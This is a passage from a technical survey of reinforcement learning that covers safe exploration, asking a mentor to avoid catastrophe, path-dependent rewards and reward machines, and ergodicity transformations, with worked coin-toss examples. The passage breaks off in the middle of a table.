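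Moldovan and Abbeel show by example that marking certain states as forbidden doesn't work, because the same action from the same state can belong to a safe policy and to an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent repeats it. Safety also requires that the agent know how to get home. If the way back is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another, an agent that can't tell which world it is in may be certain that a route exists without knowing which way to go.

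Deciding whether any policy meets the definition is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They replace the agent's many possible worlds with a single average world and subtract a penalty wherever an action's effect differs between the possible worlds. They prove that the result is a lower bound on the chance of getting home. The algorithm first computes the best return policy from every state, then searches for the most informative exploration policy that keeps this bound above δ. It repeats both calculations after every step, as the agent learns more.

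They tested this by simulating a rover for 15,000 time steps on a 2 km by 1 km stretch of real Martian terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. They measured exploration by the reduction in the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, calculated as entropy.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
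|---|---|
| None (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover learned least with ordinary exploration, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution therefore increased how much it learned, although it learned most under the most permissive of the cautious settings. A version that used the average world without the penalty did as badly as ordinary exploration. The safe method took about 6 seconds to plan each step at the 0.98 level, compared with 1.6 seconds for the ordinary one. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later achieved similar guarantees with less computation, by considering which actions are safe separately from which states the agent can reach and leave.

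A return probability below 1 brings back the robot's problem if the agent repeatedly takes the full risk it is allowed. A rover with a 98% chance of returning from each mission has only a 36% chance of returning from all fifty missions in a series. Moldovan and Abbeel could not require a certain return in their Mars example, because δ = 1 allowed no exploration. The method also needs a prior belief about the terrain that links what the rover can see to what it has not yet tried. Without that link, the rover could not tell whether its first step away from home was safe, as in the choice between Heaven and Hell.

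### Asking a mentor

A person who knows the dangers can supply the missing information. Cohen and colleagues follow their theorem with an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough from exploring, it lets a mentor choose the action. They prove that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. But Mentee must maintain beliefs over all computable environments, which no real machine can do.

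*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids this kind of calculation. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent never sees these payoffs, because in practice one can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

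Regret here is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to approach zero as the run gets longer, which is much stricter than the usual requirement that average regret per step approach zero. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at every step has low average regret but only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

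The agent can reuse a mentor's advice only by applying it to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation", meaning that if the agent takes the action the mentor would choose for a nearby input, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs.

This assumption is not enough. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the length of the run, there are environments in which the agent's regret approaches 1, meaning it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and advice about one section does not help the agent choose in the next.

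With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 0.0025%. But the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and makes about 450,000 wrong choices, so its chance of surviving is roughly 1 in 77,000.

Plaut and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how hard it is to predict a policy in the class when an adversary chooses the inputs. A finite VC dimension, a weaker requirement, is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. Their algorithm uses a standard method to predict the mentor's choice, and asks for help at random times to improve its predictions. It also asks when the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended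 the action it is about to take. The predictions make mistakes rare, and this distance rule limits the harm from any that occur. Under these assumptions, both the total regret and the rate of asking go to zero as the run gets longer.

An agent that sits still may avoid catastrophe without earning reward. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could do both in a decision process with irreversible actions and no resets, and Plaut and colleagues proved a year later that it can. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare the total rewards that each collects along its own path, so the comparison includes the reward an agent loses by ending up in Hell. In outline, the two results are linked because a harmful departure from the mentor's course can lose at most the reward of the whole run of T steps. If the agent's total chance of such a departure is at most R, the expected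 loss is on the order of T × R, and the loss per step goes to zero because R does.

Over T steps, the agent provably asks for help on at most a fraction T^(−1/(2n+2)) of them, up to constant factors, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

| Dimensions n | Fraction of steps with a question, T = 1 million | How much longer a run must be to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
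| 3 | 18% | 256 times |
| 10 | 53% | 4.2 million times |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so for most robots the bound guarantees almost no independence from the mentor within any realistic lifetime. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Because it starts with no data, it has to ask the mentor questions across the whole space of situations, and they expect that an initial data set would help considerably. They also assume that the agent observes its situation fully and measures distances between situations perfectly, so it can always tell when a situation is unfamiliar. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, which offers little protection if the mentor is reckless.

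The need for a good detector looks like a serious obstacle. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's overview of his research programme, describes tests with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor and compared several rules for when to do so.

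Elaborate detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than handing over control at random at the start of a level. In the two best rules, both simple, the agent asked for help either when its preferred action had a low probability under its own policy or with a fixed probability at every step. The fixed-probability rule works because a long, fruitless search is a sign that something is wrong, and the longer the agent searches, the more likely it is to have asked. Plaut points out that this rule succeeds only because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm. Where the first wrong move is fatal, the agent would usually ask too late.

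### Acting without a mentor

An agent that has nobody to ask for help may still be able to abstain from acting. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that already has a policy that works in familiar situations. At each step, the agent either follows this policy or abstains and receives a reward of 0. Following the policy can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount, so a catastrophe here is an enormous loss rather than an absorbing state. The agent observes the policy's reward only when it follows the policy.

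They assume that the reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar, and that the policy is beneficial in the most familiar one. An agent can then learn from small losses in slightly unfamiliar situations before it meets large ones in less familiar situations. Their algorithm follows the policy only within a trusted region around the most familiar situation, and only where earlier losses nearby haven't shown it to be harmful. The region is larger for longer runs. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, average regret per step goes to zero, though the bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

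Two impossibility results show that this depends on caution and a favourable environment. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the familiar one is infinite, an agent that always tries its policy on the first step can have infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms begin this way, by trying every action once. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret vanishes, because a single experiment may add as much regret as abstaining for the entire run. The agent can then do no better than never to act. Even that requires inaction to be safe, as it is for a surgical robot that has not yet made a cut, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

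## Path-dependent rewards and what an agent must remember

A reward is path-dependent, or non-Markovian, when it depends on earlier events and not only on the current state and action. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody ordered one earlier and is still waiting. If the state shows only what is happening now, the robot can face two identical states that call for opposite actions. A wrecked robot also earns nothing because of an earlier event, but its reward is not path-dependent in this sense because its current state records that it is wrecked.

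Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state s as

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

Here R is the immediate reward, P gives the probability of each next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The equation does not include how the agent reached s. Suppose a cup of coffee costs 1 to make and earns 5 if somebody is waiting. Making one is then worth 4 if an order is outstanding and −1 if not, but if the state doesn't record whether there is an order, R(s, a) can take only one value. An agent that learns from experience estimates that value as an average of the two. Gaon and Brafman point out that such an agent may learn to always make coffee or never make it, regardless of what people order.

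### Path dependence is not non-ergodicity

The coin-toss game also has a path-dependent reward if the state leaves out the agent's wealth. Its rewards are non-ergodic as well, but the two properties are distinct, though easy to confuse. Baumann and colleagues (2026) come close to confusing them when they write that rewards are generally non-ergodic if they depend on rewards collected earlier, which is too sweeping as a general rule. Suppose each reward is half of the previous one, plus or minus 1 on a fair coin toss. Every reward then depends on all the earlier ones, but their influence halves at each step. The expected reward converges to 0, and so does the average reward along almost every run.

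All four combinations occur. "Ergodic" in this table has the weaker, asymptotic sense.

| | Ergodic | Non-ergodic |
|---|---|---|
| Reward depends only on the present state and action | The machine that its operator services whenever it is worn | The delivery robot that starts in a random place, town or city, and can't leave |
| Reward depends on the past | Half of the previous reward, plus or minus 1 | The coin-toss game with wealth left out of the state |

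In the top right case, a robot that uses the back streets earns 85 points per trip in the town and 78 in the city. The average over many robots is 81.5 points, which no single robot earns, even though each reward depends only on the robot's location and action.

Path dependence, unlike non-ergodicity, is a property of how the designer describes the situation. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) points out that every process formally becomes a Markov decision process if the designer takes the whole history as the state.

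Ergodicity is a property of the stream of rewards that a policy produces. Adding information to the state lets the agent consider more policies, but it doesn't change the rewards under any given policy, so their time average and ensemble average stay the same.

Adding wealth to the state of the coin-toss game shows how little this can help. Let Vₙ(W) be the highest expected final wealth of an agent that has wealth W and n rounds left. The Bellman equation now applies without any difficulty:

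V₀(W) = W, and Vₙ(W) = max over F of [ ½Vₙ₋₁((1 + 0.5F)W) + ½Vₙ₋₁((1 − 0.4F)W) ].

Its solution is Vₙ(W) = 1.05ⁿ × W, with F = 1 in every round. The agent therefore stakes everything each time, even though it has all the information it could use and solves its problem exactly.

The agent does not need to know its wealth to play well. The stake that maximises expected wealth is 1 and the Kelly fraction is 0.25, whatever the agent's wealth. Baier and colleagues prove something similar for all finite decision processes with multiplicative rewards. A policy that depends only on the current state attains the highest possible expected product, provided that a product that does not converge is valued at its upper limit. If it is valued at its lower limit and the best expected value is infinite, the agent may need unlimited memory.

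### Carrying the accumulated reward

When the past does matter, the simplest fix is to store a running total. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, needed one because they minimise the average cost over the worst share of outcomes, for example the worst half. Each cost depends only on the present, but whether a further cost affects that average depends on the total so far.

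One of their examples shows what goes wrong when an agent doesn't remember the total. The agent makes two decisions, and costs at the second step are multiplied by 0.4. It can wait at no immediate cost, with a 50% chance of entering a bad state where the next step has a cost of 1, or it can incur a cost of 0.5 and be permanently safe.

| Plan | Possible total costs | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|
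| Wait, then wait | 0 or 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wait, then pay if still able to choose | 0.2 or 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pay at once | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two plans tie for best, even though paying at the second step, judged by itself, costs 0.5 and waiting costs nothing. They tie because the runs that slipped into the bad state already make up the worst half, so what happens in the other runs does not affect the criterion. The remainder of an optimal plan therefore need not be optimal here, as the Bellman equation assumes it is.

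Bäuerle and Ott add one number s to the state, the threshold beyond which costs count. After a cost c, the threshold becomes (s − c)/β, where β is the discount factor. If the agent in the example starts with s = 0.2, a free first step raises its threshold to 0.5. A payment of 0.5 stays within that threshold, so waiting and paying are equally good at the second step, and the contradiction disappears. Bäuerle and Ott prove that the agent needs nothing from the history beyond the state and s to make its decision.

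Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extend the idea to many other objectives. They call the stored number the stock. It starts at a value the designer chooses, and after each reward r, a stock of c becomes (c + r)/γ. Dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. Without discounting, the stock is the starting value plus all rewards so far, which in the coin-toss game is the agent's wealth.

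They prove that, for runs of limited length without discounting, dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end as the calculation of Vₙ did, can then maximise the expected value of any function of the final total. Replacing V₀(W) = W with V₀(W) = ln W, and leaving the rest of the recursion unchanged, gives the solution ln W + 0.0062n and lowers the best stake from 1 to 0.25. Both objectives use the same state. According to earlier work that Ávila Pires and colleagues cite, dynamic programming without the stock can handle only exponential functions of the total in this setting.

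With discounting and no last step, the guarantee covers fewer objectives. Suppose an agent can either wait and receive nothing or stop and collect a reward of 1, and it wants to maximise the probability that its discounted return is above zero. Stopping a step later is always just as good, so a method that improves the plan one step at a time can keep choosing to wait and never collect the reward. The proofs exclude such cases by requiring that a small change in the distribution of returns cause only a small change in the objective. Whether this exact requirement is necessary remains open.

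The designer can also use the starting stock to set the agent's goal. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and used the stock to specify a target final score. The agent could reach various scores within a range.

### Reward machines

The coffee robot needs to remember only whether an order is outstanding, not a running total. This takes two memory states, "nobody waiting" and "somebody waiting". An order switches the memory from the first to the second, and a delivery switches it back and earns the reward. A device like this, which reads events one at a time, moves between a finite number of states and outputs rewards, is called a reward machine. The version in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) is a Mealy machine, a standard type of automaton with outputs.

 

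If the designer pairs each state of the environment with each state of the machine, the reward depends only on the pair, and ordinary algorithms work again. A robot with 100 possible positions and a two-state machine would have 200 pairs. Because the number of pairs is finite, the theorems on ergodic chains and ergodic rewards also apply. If a policy produces a single recurrent class of pairs and no fixed cycle, its rewards are asymptotically ergodic, even if they depend strongly on the past.

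A learning agent usually has to discover the automaton that determines when it is rewarded. In the algorithms of Gaon and Brafman, the agent records whether each history earned the reward and passes these records to a program that looks for an automaton consistent with them. The agent then adds the automaton's state to its own, replays its old experience with the new states, and continues learning. Gaon and Brafman tried two such programs, L* and EDSM. L* uses queries about whether a particular history earns the reward and whether its current automaton is correct. The agent answers the first kind by trying to act the history out, and the second by exploring until it finds a history that contradicts the automaton. EDSM works without queries, by arranging the recorded histories in a tree and merging branches that seem to have the same future.

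Gaon and Brafman prove that the version with L* converges to an optimal policy with probability 1. The proof assumes that the underlying learning algorithm converges in ordinary environments, that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and that some finite automaton describes the reward. It gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

They first tested the algorithms on a bandit, a problem with a single state in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several arms. One reward required pulling arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. An ordinary learner's greedy policy picks the same arm every time, so it earns nothing. L* did much better than EDSM here because the agent can play any sequence of arms.

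The second test was a 5 × 5 grid where a robot cleans stains and picks fruit, and where moves go in the intended direction only 60% of the time. When picking fruit earned a reward only after the robot had cleaned every stain, a model-based learner given the correct automaton needed about 2 million steps. With EDSM it reached good results after about 8 million, and with L* it made no significant progress. The robot seldom reproduced the histories queried by L*, and after a set number of failures the program recorded them as unrewarded, so L* learned from wrong data. The proof assumes instead that the agent keeps trying until it succeeds. When the reward required two moves to the right just before picking, L* found the best policy and EDSM got stuck.

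*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) also uses L*, but its agent acts on the current reward machine until an observed reward contradicts it, and only then returns to experiments.

Gaon and Brafman assume that the reward for a given history is always the same. They note that when rewards are random, an agent has trouble telling chance from dependence on the past. A finite automaton also can't track wealth. If the agent stakes all its wealth each time, k heads and m tails multiply that wealth by 1.5ᵏ × 0.6ᵐ, which is different for every pair of k and m, so the automaton would need infinitely many states.

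### Q-learning without Markov states

Q-learning, one of the most common reinforcement learning algorithms, keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards r + γ × max q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The usual proof that these estimates converge to the true values assumes Markov states, so it doesn't apply if the designer leaves history that affects the reward out of the state.

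Majeed and Hutter weaken this assumption in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2018). They let the environment depend on the whole history, while the agent sees only a label shared by many histories. Q-learning converges to the optimal values if all histories with the same label have the same optimal value for each action, even if their rewards and transitions differ. The theorem also requires that rewards be bounded, that learning steps shrink at a suitable rate, and that every label remain reachable under any policy.

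Their first example has four hidden situations and two labels, with only one action. With γ = 0.9, the numbers are as follows.

| Label | Hidden situation | Reward | Next label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First | 0.24 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 4.74 |
| 0 | Second | 0 | 1 | 4.74 |
| 1 | Third | 0.76 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 5.26 |
| 1 | Fourth | 1 | 0 | 5.26 |

An agent that sees label 0 can't tell whether its reward will be 0.24 or 0. But the situation with the lower reward always leads to the better label, whose higher value exactly offsets the difference in reward. In 40 simulated runs, Q-learning converged to the correct values on average.

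The coffee robot doesn't meet the condition because making coffee has a different value when somebody is waiting. The coin-toss game doesn't meet it either if the state leaves out wealth, because the same stake is worth twice as much to an agent that is twice as rich.

Majeed and Hutter call their condition necessary as well as sufficient. It is necessary for reaching the optimal values, because one number per label can't represent two different values, but the estimates can converge without it. In *Convergence and Near Optimality of Q-Learning with Finite Memory*, Kara and Yüksel prove that Q-learning on a finite window of recent observations and actions converges to the solution of an approximate model, and they bound how far the resulting policy falls short of optimal. Convergence is therefore not evidence that the state contains enough information to recover the optimal values.

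### When a window is enough

Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023) observe in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* that most algorithms used in practice for agents with incomplete information either cut the history down to a recent window or compress it with a recurrent neural network. A sliding window of rewards can also be used to estimate long-run growth, as in the modified geometric mean, but the question here is whether it can replace the history as a state.

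In the coin-toss game, an agent can usually work out its wealth from a window of one reward. Suppose it staked a quarter of its wealth and won 12.5. A win pays half the stake, so the stake was 25, and the agent had 100 before the toss and has 112.5 now. The same reasoning works for a loss. It fails when the agent stakes nothing, because the reward is then 0 at any level of wealth, so an agent that sits out as many rounds as its window holds can no longer work out its wealth from the window.

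Suppose there is now also a fine of 10 for every round that ends with wealth below half of its all-time peak. Two agents each have a wealth of 120, but the first once had 200, while the second has never had more than 120. For the next N rounds both make the same small stakes, see the same tosses and stay close to 120, so their last N rewards are identical. Both then stake half their wealth and lose, which leaves them with about 96. The first agent pays the fine because 96 is less than half of 200, and the second doesn't. Since N can be any number, no fixed window of past rewards is long enough to determine whether the fine applies. The agent can determine this by storing one extra number, the peak so far, and replacing it with its current wealth after any round in which that is higher.

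The form of the penalty determines whether the agent can work out the peak from its rewards. If it lost a tenth of the gap between its wealth and the peak in every round, and could observe its wealth, it could calculate the peak from a single reward. With the fine, its rewards don't reveal the peak as long as it stays above the limit. Any fixed window can also be too short for the coffee robot, because a customer may have been waiting for longer than the window covers, but two memory states are enough.

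### What a window costs

Even when a window contains enough information, it can lead to a very large number of states. Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026), in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, study bandits in which every w consecutive actions must satisfy a given rule. For example, a recommender system might have to limit how often it shows the same category within any w consecutive recommendations. The state consists of the agent's last w − 1 actions, which it must remember to know which actions are allowed next. With m actions there can be m^(w − 1) states, and planning over T steps by the direct method takes time proportional to T × m^w.

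Learning also becomes harder. Regret is the reward the agent loses compared with the best permitted sequence of actions. For learners that treat every state separately, a standard regret bound grows with m^(w/2), the square root of the number of state–action pairs. The following figures are for five actions.

| Window length w | States | Factor in the standard regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
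| 5 | 625 | 56 |
| 10 | about 2 million | 3,125 |
| 20 | about 19 trillion | about 9.8 million |

Hosseini and colleagues avoid the exponential growth in regret, though not in planning time. Their agent knows exactly how its state changes, because each new action pushes out the oldest one. It has to learn only the rewards, which depend on the current action through d unknown parameters shared by all histories. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their regret bound is of order d√T + dD + w, where D is the largest number of steps needed to get from one usable history to another. For many common rules, D grows only in proportion to w.

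This result doesn't carry over to path-dependent rewards in general. In that problem, the past limits which actions the agent may take but doesn't affect the reward for taking them. If the reward could be any function of the last w actions, the agent would have up to m^w separate rewards to learn, and knowing how the window moves would not reduce that number.

Their experiments also give little evidence that planning over histories increases reward. In a test with data from a video platform and 5,000 recommendations per user, the planning agent earned an average reward of 0.484. A simpler agent that chose the best permitted action at each step, without looking ahead, earned 0.488. Neither agent broke the diversity rule. The planning agent's advantage was that it revised its policy only 57 times, while the simpler agent revised its policy at every step.

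### Forgetting and the error of a short window

A window that omits some of the history may still be good enough if the omitted part soon stops mattering. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, formalize this for an agent that receives only noisy observations of the state. Such an agent does best by maintaining a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state given everything it has observed and done. They ask how much the agent loses if it instead uses only the last N observations and actions.

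The answer depends on how fast the belief forgets its starting point. Imagine two observers who begin with different beliefs and then see the same observations. If their beliefs converge, old information has little effect on the present belief, and the agent can drop it. Kara and Yüksel rely on a theorem that bounds the expected difference between the beliefs after n steps by 2αⁿ, on a scale where 2 is the maximum, with

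α = (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_Q).

The theorem requires that the observer with the wrong initial belief not rule out anything that is actually possible. Both δ_T and δ_Q are overlaps between 0 and 1. For two states and a given action, the overlap is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of the two transition probabilities. δ_T is the smallest overlap over all pairs of states and all actions, and δ_Q is the same quantity for the observations that each state produces. If α is below 1, the loss from using a window shrinks exponentially with the window's length.

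Suppose the operator of the machine from the first section can't see whether it is worn and has only a sensor that is right with probability q. If the machine runs, a good one is worn the next day with probability 0.2 and a worn one stays worn, so the two next-day distributions overlap by 0.2. If servicing always leaves the machine in good order, the distributions after servicing overlap completely, so δ_T is the smaller overlap, 0.2. The sensor's overlap is 2(1 − q), which gives α = 1.6q. With a sensor that is right 55% of the time, α is 0.88, and after 20 days the bound on the difference between beliefs falls from 2 to about 0.16.

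The bound gets worse as the sensor improves. Once q exceeds 0.625, α is above 1 and the bound is uninformative. A perfect sensor gives α = 1.6, even though the operator then needs only the latest reading. The condition is therefore sufficient but far from necessary. Kara and Yüksel note that weaker conditions also lead to approximation results, though without an explicit rate. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2024) relaxes the requirements further by measuring the distance between beliefs in other ways.

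The condition fails when the effect of the starting state never fades. If wealth is hidden in the coin-toss game, an agent with 100 and one with 200 that stake the same fractions of their wealth and see the same tosses will always differ by a factor of two. Their possible next levels of wealth don't overlap, so δ_T is 0 and α is at least 1. This doesn't affect the choice of stake, because the best fraction is the same at every level of wealth. It does matter when the agent is fined for falling below half its peak, because an agent that doesn't remember its peak can't tell how much it can lose before the fine applies.

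## Transforming the return so that its changes are ergodic

In the coin-toss game, an agent that knows its wealth stakes all of it if it maximises expected final wealth, and a quarter of it if it maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth. The logarithm helps because its change from one round to the next is ergodic, while the change in wealth is not. A function of the return whose changes are ergodic is called an ergodicity transformation. If the agent's reward is the change in the transformed return, an ordinary algorithm that maximises expected reward will also maximise the long-run growth of a single run. The function is hard to find when nobody knows how the rewards arise.

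### When the dynamics are known

Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, start with a person who must choose between two random processes for her wealth. She wants the one that is almost certain to be ahead if she waits long enough. She can't compare them by wealth gained per year, because if both grow exponentially, both rates become infinite in the long run. But any increasing function h of wealth is higher for whichever process has more wealth, so she can compare the long-run rates of change of h instead, as long as these are finite.

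Peters and Adamou look for an h whose changes over equal periods are independent of one another and have the same distribution. By the law of large numbers, the average change along one run then equals the expected change. If wealth also moves without jumps, h must follow Brownian motion with drift,

dh = α dt + β dB,

where α is a steady trend, β is the constant strength of the noise, and dB is a random step with mean 0 and variance dt. Independence is sufficient but not necessary, since the rewards of the regularly serviced machine are ergodic in the long run without it.

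To find h, suppose that wealth x follows dx = a(x) dt + b(x) dB, so that both the trend and the noise may depend on the level of wealth. Noise of size b(x) in wealth becomes noise of size h′(x)b(x) in h. This is the same at every level only if the slope h′(x) is proportional to 1/b(x), which gives

h(x) = ∫ β/b(x) dx.

| Size of the noise at wealth x | Transformation h(x), up to scale |
|---|---|
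| Constant | x |
| Proportional to √x | √x |
| Proportional to x | ln x |
| Proportional to e⁻ˣ | eˣ |

The trend of h must be constant too, and the noise has already fixed the shape of h. Peters and Adamou show that both requirements hold only if

a(x) = b(x) × (α/β + b′(x)/2).

Geometric Brownian motion meets this condition for every growth rate μ and volatility σ. Its logarithm has the trend μ − σ²/2, which is the time-average growth rate. The condition fails for an investor who also adds a fixed amount from her salary each year. The random changes in her wealth are still proportional to it, so h would have to be the logarithm, but the same savings raise the logarithm more when her wealth is small than when it is large. If her wealth keeps growing, this effect fades, and the logarithm is a good approximation in the long run.

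If a person maximises the expected value of h, economists call h her utility function and usually attribute its shape to her taste for risk. Peters and Adamou propose that the shape can instead reflect her circumstances. On their account, a person whose gains and losses simply add up should be indifferent to risk, and a person whose wealth compounds should maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth.

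### The logarithm in the coin-toss game

When an agent stakes a fraction F, the logarithm of its wealth changes by ln(1 + 0.5F) on heads and by ln(1 − 0.4F) on tails. Wealth does not appear in either expression. At a constant stake, the changes are therefore independent and have the same distribution, and their average along almost every run converges to their expected value, g(F). (They are not Brownian, because wealth jumps at each toss, but the law of large numbers doesn't require that.)

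The logarithm makes the changes ergodic at every stake, so the agent can use it to compare stakes. As with the untransformed reward, the discount factor does not affect the best stake, because the expected reward at stake F is g(F) whatever the agent's wealth, and today's stake does not affect later rewards. At a constant stake, the expected discounted sum is g(F)/(1 − γ), which peaks at F = 0.25 for every γ below 1.

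### Learning the function from data

In 2025 Baumann and colleagues proposed a way to estimate h from a recorded run, without knowing a(x) or b(x). They borrowed the idea of a variance-stabilising transformation from statistics, where it serves to make the spread of a quantity the same at every level. The reasoning is the same as for the integral above, with a measured spread in place of b(x). The method has four steps:

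1. Record a run and, for each step, note the return R and the square of the next change, (ΔR)².
2. Plot ln (ΔR)² against R and fit a smooth curve with LOESS, a method that fits a separate small regression around each point.
3. Take the exponential of the curve. This gives m(R), an estimate of the mean squared change when the return is R.
4. Integrate one over its square root: h(R) = ∫ dR/√m(R).

Strictly, m should be the variance of the change, not its mean square. Baumann and colleagues use the mean square because the average change may itself depend on the return, and estimating that average would add another step. They show that the variance and the mean square are approximately proportional if a suitable h exists.

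For the coin-toss game we can check the method by hand. At wealth u the change is 0.5Fu or −0.4Fu, so its mean square is ½(0.25 + 0.16)F²u² = 0.205F²u². The variance is 0.2025F²u², which is indeed proportional to it. The integral is

h(u) = ∫ du/(√0.205 × Fu) ≈ (2.21/F) ln u,

plus a constant. This is the logarithm on a different scale.

Smoothing logarithms introduces a small error. The average of ln 0.25 and ln 0.16 is ln 0.2, so the fitted curve estimates 0.2F²u² instead of 0.205F²u². Here the error affects only the scale of h, but it would distort the shape of h if the noise distribution varied with the return. Rewards of exactly zero cause a more practical problem, because their logarithm is minus infinity and many tasks give no reward at most steps.

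The paper's pseudocode integrates exp(m) over time steps, whereas the definition integrates 1/√m over the return. In the coin-toss game with a full stake and a wealth of 100, m is 2,050, and exp(2,050) has 891 digits. The exp(m) looks like a misprint, since the exponential belongs in step 3, where it undoes the logarithm. The 2026 review by Baumann and colleagues shortens the procedure to smoothing and then interpolating a function h, which leaves out the inverse square root and the integral. Implementations should follow the definition.

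### Results in the coin-toss game

Baumann and colleagues trained PPO once with the change in the logarithm of wealth as the reward, and once with the change in an h estimated from a single run at full stake. They tested each policy as before, with 100 runs of 1,000 rounds. The last row of the table gives calculated values for comparison.

| | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth | Growth per round implied by the median |
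|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, logarithm | 5,645 | 15,883 | 0.40% |
| PPO, learned h | 17,517 | 956,884 | 0.52% |
| Constant stake of 0.25 | 49,800 | 24.8 million (expected value) | 0.62% |

Both agents did far better than the earlier one, which learned from the untransformed reward, but neither matched the Kelly fraction. A constant stake of about 0.10 would produce the first agent's median and an expected wealth of about 15,900, almost exactly its mean, so that agent seems to have staked well under half of the Kelly fraction. The second agent's median fits a constant stake of about 0.15, which would give an expected wealth of about 153,000. The agent's actual mean was much higher, which suggests a few very lucky runs, a somewhat larger stake, or both.

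These results don't show that the learned function is better than the logarithm, since in this game it should match the logarithm apart from scale and estimation error. Each row describes one trained policy, and Baumann and colleagues note that the numbers differ between training runs. Some of their agents trained on transformed returns got stuck at a stake of zero.

Such policies may be cautious partly because the objective is nearly flat. Raising the stake from 0.10 to 0.25 increases the expected reward by only about 0.002 per round, while the reward at the higher stake has a standard deviation of 0.11. An agent would have to try each stake for about 3,000 rounds before the difference between their average rewards equalled one standard error.

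Short tests are also a poor guide to the quality of a winning policy. In a smaller demonstration in *An ergodicity perspective on reinforcement learning*, Baumann trained PPO on the logarithmic reward for 10,000 episodes of 100 tosses. All ten of his test runs of that length ended above the starting wealth, but this was partly luck. A player at the Kelly fraction has only a 69% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses, and a 2.5% chance of being ahead in all ten runs. Even with a tiny stake, these chances are only 86% and 23%.

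A run at full stake that starts at 100 has at most about a 7% chance of ever reaching 17,500. The recorded run will therefore usually contain no information about the levels of wealth that a successful agent later reaches, so using the learned function h at those levels requires extrapolation. This is less risky when h is a simple curve like the logarithm than in an environment where the noise behaves differently at high returns.

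### Relearning the function after every episode

In the coin-toss game, one transformation is enough for all stakes. In other environments a new policy may change how the return grows, so Baumann and colleagues built the estimation of h into a learning algorithm. They chose REINFORCE, a basic method that plays a whole episode and then makes the actions it took more or less likely, depending on the reward. Their version, "ergodic REINFORCE", estimates a new h from each episode and scores the episode by the average change in h. The intermediate values cancel, so the score is simply

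[h(final return) − h(initial return)] / number of steps.

Re-estimating h can change what the agent maximises. In the coin-toss game, a run at stake F produces an h with the factor 2.21/F, so the expected score is 2.21 × g(F)/F. The table below compares this with the score under a fixed logarithm.

| Stake F | Expected score, fixed logarithm | Expected score, h relearned at each stake |
|---|---|---|
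| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.108 |
| 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.088 |
| 0.25 | 0.0062 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

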